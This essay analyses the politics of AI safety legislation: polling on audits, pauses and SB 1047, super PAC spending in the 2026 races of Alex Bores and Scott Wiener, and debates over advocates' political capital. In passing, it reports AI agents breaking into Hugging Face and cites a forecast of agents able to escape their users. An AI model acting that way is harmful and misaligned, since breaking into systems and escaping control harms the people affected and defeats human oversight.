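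Support for stopping development depends even more on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Voters chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they chose mandatory safeguards over the ban by 66% to 21%. The wording of the ban was almost identical in both questions, so 42 points of its support came from the lack of a milder option.

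The parties also split on this measure, with 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans choosing a ban over no regulation in the institute's published results. That 17-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the institute's report says was the widest between the parties in the survey.

In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Since 66 percent chose safeguards over a ban, at least 48 percent must have given both answers (82 plus 66, minus 100). The two answers can be consistent, because a model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But they suggest that many people who support a pause in principle would not back a bill that imposed one.

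The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly has hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February, and AP-NORC found 64 percent after the July attack and the September warnings. The pollsters offered slightly different answer options, but a large shift would probably have shown up.

### How wording moves the answer

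Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. This is especially a problem when the statement mentions no drawbacks. The "off switch" statement in the June survey didn't say who would control the switch, how it would work or what it might break. Members of Congress disagree about whether the company or the government should control it, and the 86 percent support for the idea doesn't show which option respondents prefer.

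The Maryland questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows that people can find nearly opposite arguments convincing. The argument that the government shouldn't wait for harm before it regulates AI was convincing to 83 percent, and the argument that it should step in only on clear evidence of a problem was convincing to 60 percent. At least 43 percent therefore found both convincing. After hearing both sides, people still favoured the proposal by 79 to 20 percent.

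The polls on SB 1047 show the effect of a one-sided description. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found that 28 percent of the 1,005 likely voters surveyed between 9 and 12 August supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The polling firm, Bold Decision, gave respondents no reason to support the bill. It first told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state, and then that the bill would set up an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It added that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them.

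The part about the agency had some basis, because Wiener had not yet removed the agency from the bill. The part about startups was misleading, because hardly any small company could afford enough computing power to fall under the bill. The memo doesn't name a client, but this was probably the poll that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting just before the final votes, which showed a plurality against the bill.

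The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against, and described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm. The institute's later release, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, reported 65 percent in favour of the existing text and 25 percent against. The supporters' wording also favoured their side. When the AI Policy Institute (2024) asked about parts of the bill separately, it described the shutdown duty as letting developers disable a model "in case of an emergency" and the public computing cluster as supporting "safe AI research and innovation", without mentioning an objection to either.

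After critics complained about these polls, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new one with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. Their question mentioned the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It gave the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power and hurt open-source AI, then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of the 1,018 likely voters polled on 13 and 14 September supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

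The joint poll's result is very close to the supporters' own results, and its net support is 55 points higher than Bold Decision's. Neither sampling error of about 3 points nor the passage of a month can explain the difference, so Bold Decision's wording must account for most of it. The joint poll may still overstate support for the bill a little, because the supporters' argument came last and the opponents' argument about open-source AI was less vivid than a threat to jobs. But a critic had agreed to the wording, which makes the poll the best single estimate of what voters thought of SB 1047.

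The supporters' lead shrank over two further questions in the joint poll. After more arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents, which cut the lead from 37 points to 26. When voters also learned who was on each side, the result was 48 to 33, a lead of 15 points.

| Share siding with the bill (%) | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
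| First description | 62 | 68 | 53 |
| After more arguments | 54 | 61 | 46 |
| After names on each side | 48 | 50 | 47 |

Almost all of the last drop in support came from Democrats, who had just read that Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor opposed the bill. The arguments also changed between questions, so the names may not be the only cause. Still, backing a popular measure seems to become politically riskier when leaders of the voters' own party oppose it, and SB 1047 faced an unusual amount of such opposition.

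Opponents of regulation have criticised the other side's polls on similar grounds. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, criticises a survey report by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for their effect on support for Democrats. ITIF objects that the report emphasised the 69 percent who thought an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, and played down a nearly even split between optimists (44 percent) and pessimists (41 percent). It also objects to a test advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. Blue Rose Research's slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), support part of the complaint. But on another question in the slides, about AI's long-term effect on society, 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic, so a small change in what the question asks about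 can turn a near tie into a two-to-one lead for pessimists.

### Choosing between packages

Polls that ask about one rule at a time don't show what people would give up to get it. In a conjoint experiment, people instead see two policy packages side by side and choose the one they prefer. Researchers pick each feature at random, so if people tend to choose packages with a certain feature, the feature itself must be the reason.

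Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 in which 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US compared packages of rules for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The packages varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

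The purpose of the rules mattered most. People picked packages that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time and packages that put innovation first roughly 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred rules made by governments and rules set internationally, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

The 56 percent understates the preference for safety. If the researchers drew the features independently, both packages had the same purpose in half of the pairs, so purpose could not affect those choices. Safety must then have won about 62 percent of the pairs in which the purposes differed, since the average of 50 and 62 is 56. That is still well short of the eight in ten who preferred careful development to rapid development in a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported in December. The US was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety, so averaging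 across seven countries explains part of the difference, but not all of it. People probably also care somewhat less about safety when it is one feature among several than when a pollster asks only about safety.

Americans preferred government rules to company rules but had no clear preference between national and international ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred leaving regulation to firms. Left–right ideology made no difference to these choices. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others but government authority more strongly. Legislators and the people they meet at work mostly belong to this group.

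People rated even the less popular packages above the midpoint, so few voters would punish a legislator for choosing one of them. The experiment can't show how much audits, licences or bars on release would change support, because its packages included none of them. A version that varied those provisions and the override of state law would come much closer to measuring those effects.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

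Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The ranking dates from early 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from AI company staff, so AI has probably moved up. In the May poll that Balara reported, nearly eight in ten voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they did not have to rank it against prices, health care or immigration.

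A legislator can lose votes by backing a popular measure if its opponents care more about it than its supporters do. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70 percent favour audits of AI developers and 15 percent oppose them. If the issue would change the votes of one supporter in 200 and one opponent in 20, a legislator who backs audits would gain 350 votes and lose 750, a net loss of 400 before counting the effect of any money opponents spend.

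A candidate also gains little from supporting pre-release tests if the other candidate's voters want them too and neither party has an advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Either party could still gain an advantage, but research on whether campaigns can create public concern is mixed. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, suggests that politicians may do better to respond to concerns voters already have, and notes that events can change those concerns quickly.

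Voters' concerns about AI are mostly about money and work. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 58 percent wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the expense of company profits, while 20 percent preferred incentives for innovation. The firm tells campaigners that talking about policy specifics misses the point for voters. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, argue that abstract appeals to human dignity have had little political effect, while local fights over data centres have brought out both progressives and Trump supporters. Third-party audit requirements have no similar group of supporters. In the Verasight survey, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about a dispute between the government and Anthropic to say whom they trusted to judge a model's safety.

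### What officials think

Legislators might also reject popular measures because they disagree with them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Most of the Republican officials surveyed therefore supported regulation before any of the state frontier bills existed.

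72 percent of these officials thought that rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would benefit the country, but only 52 percent said the same of auditing hiring systems for bias. This is a rare example of audits drawing less support than a general safety rule, but it is weak evidence about audits of frontier AI, because bias in hiring is a separate and more partisan subject. More than half of the officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives influence to whoever informs them, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts.

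Politicians can also be wrong about what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed US state politicians in 2014 and found that those in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies on nine issues. Republicans accounted for much of the error, probably in part because Republican citizens contacted legislators' offices more often. The survey did not cover AI, but legislators could similarly misjudge support for an AI bill when companies and investors contact them far more often than the bill's ordinary supporters do. Backers of SB 1047 made that complaint about the campaign against it.

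### Popular clauses that legislators dropped

Judging by polls alone, politicians would lose little support by backing required testing, published results, outside review, whistleblower protection or an off switch, and only a little more by backing a federal power to block a dangerous model. They would lose much more by backing a halt to development when safeguards are offered as an alternative, or by overriding state laws without replacing them.

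Legislators have mostly agreed with voters about disclosure and the most politically risky measures, but they have treated outside review and release bars as far riskier than voters' answers imply. Verasight found 89 percent support for both publishing test results and independent review. California and New York kept the publication requirement but dropped independent review. Neither state has a release bar, although four in five adults would let the government block a risky system. Voters' preferences can't explain why only one of two equally popular clauses survived, so the opposition to audits must have come mainly from developers, their trade associations and the governors.

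The Bold Decision poll suggests that voters might turn against these clauses once opponents have described them. Its wording criticized a new agency and large fines but didn't mention audits or safety tests. Wiener dropped the agency three days after the interviews ended, and cut the fines in SB 53 a year later. The timing doesn't show that the poll influenced either decision. But a clause that opponents can describe as bureaucracy or punishment may be a political liability even when nine in ten people like the idea behind it.

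## Elections and the fate of sponsors

Losing a seat is the most serious political cost a sponsor can face. AI companies and their investors raised tens of millions of dollars for the 2026 US elections, partly to make that threat believable. The legislators who sponsored California's and New York's frontier AI laws both ran for Congress that year, so their races offer early evidence on whether voters or donors punish sponsors of such rules.

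### How researchers measure lost votes

Economists have tested whether governments lose votes over economic reforms, a different kind of law from AI safety rules. Ciminelli, Furceri and colleagues (2019) compared data on reforms in 90 economies between 1973 and 2014 with the vote shares of governing parties in *The Political Costs of Reforms*, an IMF study. Most of these reforms loosened rules on trade, finance, utilities or hiring. Governments lost votes for reforms made in the year before an election, but reforms made earlier in the term had no significant effect.

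Alesina, Furceri and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Reforms and Elections*, explain the timing with data from 66 democracies. Growth takes almost four years to pick up after a reform, so voters in an election year may see its losses and none of its gains. Voters also punished reforms made in a slump and sometimes rewarded those made in a boom. Single-party governments lost more than the leading party in a coalition, probably because voters knew whom to blame.

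These estimates may be too low, because a government that is popular for other reasons can more safely take on a risky reform. Alesina and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking at reforms that IMF loan programmes required, reforms that followed democratic progress in a country's trading partners, and countries where governments can't choose the election date. All three approaches produced larger estimated losses. The same bias affects evidence on AI bills. Their best-known sponsors come from San Francisco and Manhattan, where a Democrat has little to fear from Republicans. A legislator from a marginal district who worried about the industry's money may never have written a bill.

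*One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), a study of US health reform by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how much a single vote can hurt a legislator at the next election. It compares House Democrats who voted for the 2010 law with the 34 who voted against it. Supporters did worse that November, even after allowing for how their districts leaned, mostly because constituents came to see them as more liberal. In a simulated election where Democrats in competitive districts had all voted no, the party kept about 25 more seats on average, which would have been just enough for a majority.

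In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Leah Stokes found that Ontario's governing party lost between 4 and 10 percent of the vote near wind turbines, an effect that reached about 3 kilometres. Voters blamed the provincial government, which was responsible for the policy, and not the federal party. Climate policy was broadly popular, but its burdens fell on particular places where people could see them.

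The cost of a frontier AI rule falls on a handful of developers, so few voters bear it directly. Data centres, by contrast, affect the people who live near them, as wind turbines do. If a sponsor loses votes over AI safety rules, the most likely cause is advertising funded by the developers.

### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million network to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The *Leading the Future* page of Molly White's Citation Needed tracker describes the network as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The two share a strategist. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thinks the network's founders were reacting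 to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

Public First followed a few months later as a counterweight. Its founders include Brad Carson, the ARI president who opposed federal preemption. Former Republican congressman Chris Stewart runs its Republican arm, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The network's nonprofit parent, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic and doesn't have to name its donors.

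| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m | Public First Action, $24m; staff of Anthropic and other AI companies |
| Raised by the super PACs | $80.8m | About $29.7m by the end of September 2026 |
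| Spent on races | $37.6m | $26.4m |
| Largest sum on one candidate | $8.2m against Alex Bores | $15.0m for Alex Bores |

The Public First figures are the totals from its committees' filings, as reported in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, excluding transfers between the committees.

Estimates of Leading the Future's funds differ. The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its main donors' gifts at $125 million. The lower figure fits the other accounts better. The lead committee raised $75 million and had paid out about $52 million, which leaves $23 million, and WIRED reported that the network finished the election with just over $20 million. The $140 million may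 include pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors.

Public First's money is harder to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that its gifts not be spent on elections. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, the $24 million it passed to the super PACs came from donors the public can't identify.

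The networks' advertisements mostly avoided AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned it. In Utah, Leading the Future funded an ad praising the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas it promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First similarly ran one ad for a Texas Republican and another for a Texas Democrat. The closest Gober's television ad came to AI policy was a reference to technology investment that would "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

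An early ad against Bores was an exception, attacking laws like the RAISE Act for creating a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). That is an argument against any state regulation, so it would apply equally to laws with and without audits. Like lobbying totals, spending on such ads can't be assigned to particular provisions.

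### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in October 2025. The district is a Democratic stronghold, so the primary winner would very probably win the seat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, nearly all the money it spent opposing candidates in the 2026 elections.

He lost on 23 June. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives the unofficial result with 94 percent of scanners counted:

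| Candidate | Share of the vote (%) |
|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 39.04 |
| Alex Bores | 35.01 |
| Jack Schlossberg | 10.79 |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7.09 |
| George Conway | 6.09 |

Lasher, also a member of the Assembly, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. No AI company spent heavily on his behalf, but the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him, and Governor Hochul endorsed him. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Candidates who had sponsored the RAISE Act won 74 percent of the vote between them.

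Published totals for AI spending on the race run from $21 million to $29 million, mostly because they cover different groups.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | – | – | $21.3m | The two networks |
| Citation Needed | $13.2m | $8.2m | $21.4m | The two networks |
| Transformer, with Citation Needed's figure for the attacks | $15.0m | $8.2m | $23.2m | The two networks |
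| WYSU | – | – | Over $23m | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Rogelberg | $19m | $8m | $27m | The two networks and other AI safety groups |
| WYSU | – | – | Over $29m | All AI and tech groups |

Spending by two other groups explains the difference between $23 million and $27 million. The crypto investor Chris Larsen spent $3.3 million on Bores through a group called You Can Push Back, and a committee called Dream NYC had spent almost $0.6 million by early June, according to Transformer. Adding both to Public First's $15 million gives the $19 million that Rogelberg reports. Describing the whole $27 million as Anthropic's and OpenAI's is therefore misleading. The gap between $13.2 million and $15 million is probably due to late filings, since the lower figure is from October and the higher one from December.

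Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Calvin also noticed that the network didn't celebrate the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. WYSU similarly concluded that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

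Polls from March allow a rough check. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* published one from each network:

| | Public First's poll (%) | Leading the Future's poll (%) | June result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 20 | 11 | 35 |
| Lasher | 19 | 6 | 39 |

Bores gained between 15 and 24 points after March, but Lasher, who had no AI super PAC attacking him, gained between 20 and 33. Much of both men's rise must have come from undecided voters and supporters of weaker candidates. The polls don't rule out a backlash in Bores's favour, but his rise alone is poor evidence for one.

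AI groups also paid for advertising that supported Bores. By early June, they had spent $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against him. The final totals were about $19 million and $8 million, so more than $13 million of the support arrived in the last weeks. Nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the supporting money, or of Bloomberg's money.

Bores lost by four points. If the attacks moved just over 2 percent of voters from him to Lasher, they decided the race, and an effect of that size would not show up in the polls. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead in March, which is some evidence that Bores would have lost anyway. I lean towards thinking the attacks made Bores better known and lost him some votes, with a net effect too small to detect.

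A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that a victory would prove to other leaders that "the spending can be withstood". After losing, he said the industry had learned "how ready people are to push back". Both statements can be true, but a narrow defeat is weaker evidence for his case than a win would have been.

### Scott Wiener and other sponsors

In November, San Francisco voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to the House seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He beat Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat who serves on the city's Board of Supervisors. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan, though the endorsement may have had nothing to do with AI.

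*Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reported that supporters spent at least $18 million to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. Leading the Future spent almost all the money it used to oppose candidates on Bores, and ran no comparable campaign against Wiener. Wiener's SB 1047 was the harsher bill, so the network did not choose its target by the severity of the rules. It may have judged that Wiener was too likely to win, or that defeating him in San Francisco would cost too much.

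Two state legislators also won their races. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state Senate seat after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and said he would keep working on the issue. In Illinois, La Shawn Ford, who had backed state rules on AI and cryptocurrency, won a Democratic primary for Congress although Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). He then won the general election in November. Most of what is known about the opposition to Ford concerns crypto, so his win shows that a candidate can withstand this kind of spending but is weaker evidence about the political cost of AI rules.

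Of the five sponsors here, only Bores lost, and he lost to another of the five. But the sample is small and not random. It would leave out any sponsor who decided not to run or who quietly dropped a bill to avoid a fight.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Most of it went to primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the super PAC networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics of the industry took this as a sign that the super PACs knew how unpopular AI had become.

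Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election. Roughly half went to one competitive race, for the US Senate in South Carolina, and most of the rest went to safe seats. In South Carolina it backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, a much clearer verdict than in any of the candidates' races.

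A super PAC can hide such losses in its overall win rate by backing many safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, which claimed success in about 92 percent of its races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. About half of its $154.5 million was spent backing losers. White found the same pattern in the AI networks' results. They won all their safe races, but most of their money in competitive races was spent backing losers.

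Each network has described its results favourably. Public First called November "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but in June it had lost the race it spent the most on, and most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. After Bores's defeat in June, Leading the Future promised to keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

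The simplest explanation for the November results is party. Democrats won control of both chambers, so a super PAC that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose regardless of its position on AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races, but voters who rejected a data centre were not voting on safety plans or audits.

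### Why these races don't isolate a vote for AI rules

Nyhan and colleagues could estimate the electoral penalty for a vote because members of one party had split on a prominent law. Congress has held no floor vote on a frontier AI bill, so its members can't be compared in the same way. In the Manhattan primary, both leading candidates had sponsored the same act, so the result couldn't show a penalty for supporting it. At most, it could show a penalty for being the sponsor the industry chose to attack.

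State legislatures provide slightly more evidence. Every seat in the California Assembly was up for election in November 2024, about ten weeks after members voted on SB 1047, so a researcher could compare the results of Democrats who voted for the bill with those of Democrats who didn't. If there were 45 in the first group and 15 in the second, and each result varied by about 5 points for unrelated reasons, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 4 points or more. The actual effect was probably much smaller, because few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

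The super PACs prefer candidates who are likely to win, so a raw comparison of results would make their support look more powerful than it is. Kovacevich told Fortune that incumbents, whom AI groups usually support, overwhelmingly beat newcomers in any case. Leading the Future may have attacked Bores because he had a real chance of winning, which would make the attack look less harmful than it was.

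### What deterrence would look like

The money may matter most by discouraging candidates from running and lawmakers from proposing bills. White told NPR that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat" to other candidates, and Kovacevich agreed that the networks were partly sending a signal to politicians. During the campaign, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026). None of them offered data on whether the spending has had this effect.

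If legislators are being deterred, legislative records should show it. Those who plan to run for Congress would introduce fewer frontier AI bills than those who don't, or would co-sponsor bills instead of leading them. Sponsors would drop audit requirements and bans on release before the first hearing. These effects should be largest in states where the super PACs are active, including California, where Google and Meta are funding a group that focuses on state legislative races.

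A simple count of bills would miss this. Suppose legislators planning to run for Congress introduced 10 frontier bills in one session and 12 in the next, while everyone else went from 20 to 40. The total would have risen from 30 to 52, hiding any deterrent effect of the money. If the first group had kept pace with the others, it would have introduced 20 bills in the second session, so deterrence likely prevented 8. That estimate assumes the two groups are otherwise alike, which they may not be.

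The record so far is mixed. Illinois legislators passed their audit law in 2026, after Leading the Future had begun spending, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. That bill had gained no new sponsors by the midterms, which could reflect deterrence, but most bills gain none in an election year. The state sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first in which legislators can plan their bills knowing how both Bores and Wiener fared.

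## Effects on credibility, allies and later bills

A fight over a bill can use up political capital that its supporters need for later bills, but it can also win allies and teach legislators about the subject. People who took part in the fights over AI rules disagree about which happened. Some say that ambitious bills used up goodwill. Others say that losing bills made later ones easier to pass, or that advocates had little political capital to lose because most politicians had never heard their case.

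Nearly all the evidence is testimony from people whose work depends on the answer. Participants know who attended a meeting, what each side offered and which clause a negotiator gave up, but they know much less about why a governor signed or what a legislator would have done without the campaign. Forecasts deserve more weight than explanations given after the outcome, and so do admissions that hurt the speaker's own case.

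### Bold bills and lost goodwill

Two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early. To justify strict rules on technology that doesn't exist yet, advocates have to describe a vivid danger. Their written work usually hedges, but the hedges get lost in short meetings and press reports, and officials remember the dire scenario. If that scenario doesn't happen, officials take the next warning less seriously.

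The main example of damaged credibility is the warning that AI would help people make pathogens. Leicht says it left some decision-makers more alarmed than the evidence justified, and that advocates who had relied on it lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the rules for general-purpose models. When the whole AI Act was in danger, they ended up on the same side as a broad civil society coalition, and Leicht thinks the coalition's unpopularity with industry and the right made the advocates less popular with them too. Leicht would have put the effort into AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, because the institutes gained expertise without making many enemies.

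Leicht also predicted that SB 1047's critics, who had kept up their opposition despite large concessions, would regroup quickly against the next bill because they now knew each other and knew which attacks worked. The prediction was half right, since SB 53 drew far fewer registered opponents than SB 1047, but investors did organise through the super PACs that attacked Alex Bores.

Some safety advocates go further and blame SB 1047 for turning Ted Cruz and JD Vance against AI rules and for committing Newsom and Pelosi to doing very little. Newsom's later record doesn't fit this, since he signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047 and revived the "kill switch" idea in 2026. Cruz did draft the Senate's moratorium on state laws, but a year later he was negotiating a federal bill with a Democrat. Republicans also had other reasons to oppose AI rules, including a general dislike of regulation and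 a wish to undo Biden's executive order on AI.

The claim about pathogens is harder to assess because Leicht names no official who stopped listening. Early warnings can also gain credibility with time. Leicht's list of technologies that did not exist in 2024 included models that could help with large cyberattacks and agents that could escape their users. About nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so officials who had heard that warning early had a reason to trust its source more. Leicht concedes that the argument for waiting is weaker if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, with no smaller incidents first.

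SB 53 required much less than SB 1047 and met much less resistance, which suggests that modest demands can save political capital. A common objection is that they don't. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes SB 1047 as a bill with a fairly light touch, and the industry fought it anyway. But SB 1047 would have barred the release of some models and required developers to be able to shut them down, so it is a poor example of a modest demand.

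### Losing bills and later wins

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored both California bills. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, she argued that SB 1047 had a "delayed payoff". The campaign built a working relationship with Wiener's office and an alliance that included unions and Hollywood actors. It also got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI and caught the attention of Newsom, and his working group then supplied the core of SB 53.

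Revanur thinks the benefit also extended to other states, because legislators in New York and Illinois had seen another state pass a frontier law despite the lobbying, and its governor get credit for signing it. Illinois legislators had passed their audit bill the day before Revanur discussed it. OpenAI supported that bill although, according to the interviewer, it had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53.

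Encode was also careful not to make a permanent enemy of OpenAI. In 2025, while legislators were negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel with a subpoena from the company during dinner at home. Revanur criticised this publicly but mildly, because Encode expected to meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state. Revanur believes OpenAI's later shift showed that this restraint was right, but also attributes the shift to pressure from the company's own employees and a realisation that fighting every rule wasn't working.

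The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the best objection, which is that SB 53 was a much weaker bill and passed after new reasoning models had already made people more worried about AI. Revanur called these fair critiques, said that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory", and acknowledged that its supporters had to give up the audits. These admissions make the rest of her account more believable. In a heading in the written summary of the interview, *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists...* (2026), Qureshi claimed that SB 1047 "had to fail" for SB 53 to succeed, but Revanur said only that one could make that argument.

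In other fields, failed provisions rarely come back, as Kang found for energy policy. Most of the provisions Kang studied died in committee, whereas SB 1047 passed both houses, so a successor was more likely from the start. Even so, only the milder parts of SB 1047 have become law in California. The campaign may well have made the disclosure duties easier to pass, but there is no sign that it did the same in California for the bar on releasing certain models or the checks on compute customers.

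Allies gained in one fight may also be of limited use in another. Encode and ARI helped to assemble family-first conservatives, bereaved mothers and musicians against federal preemption, and a colleague of Revanur's runs monthly calls that reach hundreds of allies. Revanur says that because of the trust this has built, an ally with doubts about a line in a bill will talk it over on the phone. But Revanur admits that people with different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. Leicht later made a similar complaint, that the alliance could block a trade on preemption but couldn't make one.

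### Awareness as the constraint

Other advocates think the main problem is that officials don't understand the issue. They say a few hundred to a thousand officials shape AI policy, and most have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. Because few of these officials are opponents yet, they argue, each conversation can add a supporter, so advocacy builds political capital.

Maxime Fournes, a leader of the campaign group PauseAI, makes a similar argument about the public. Fournes says the group's real product is a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk, which would help with many policies besides a pause, such as an international AI agency. PauseAI campaigns for a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. Fournes was also discussing the group's shortage of money, so the argument may partly be an appeal to donors.

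The main evidence is that more politicians now talk about the subject. By one advocate's count, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, split almost evenly between the parties, up from a handful in early 2023. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found limited knowledge of AI and substantial demand for government action among 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. AI was not yet strongly polarising in those countries, so advocates still have many uncommitted people to reach.

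Information seems to change newcomers' views of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend and the survey had no comparison group, so legislators required to attend a briefing might react quite differently.

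Experts were similarly hard to persuade in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was not statistically significant.

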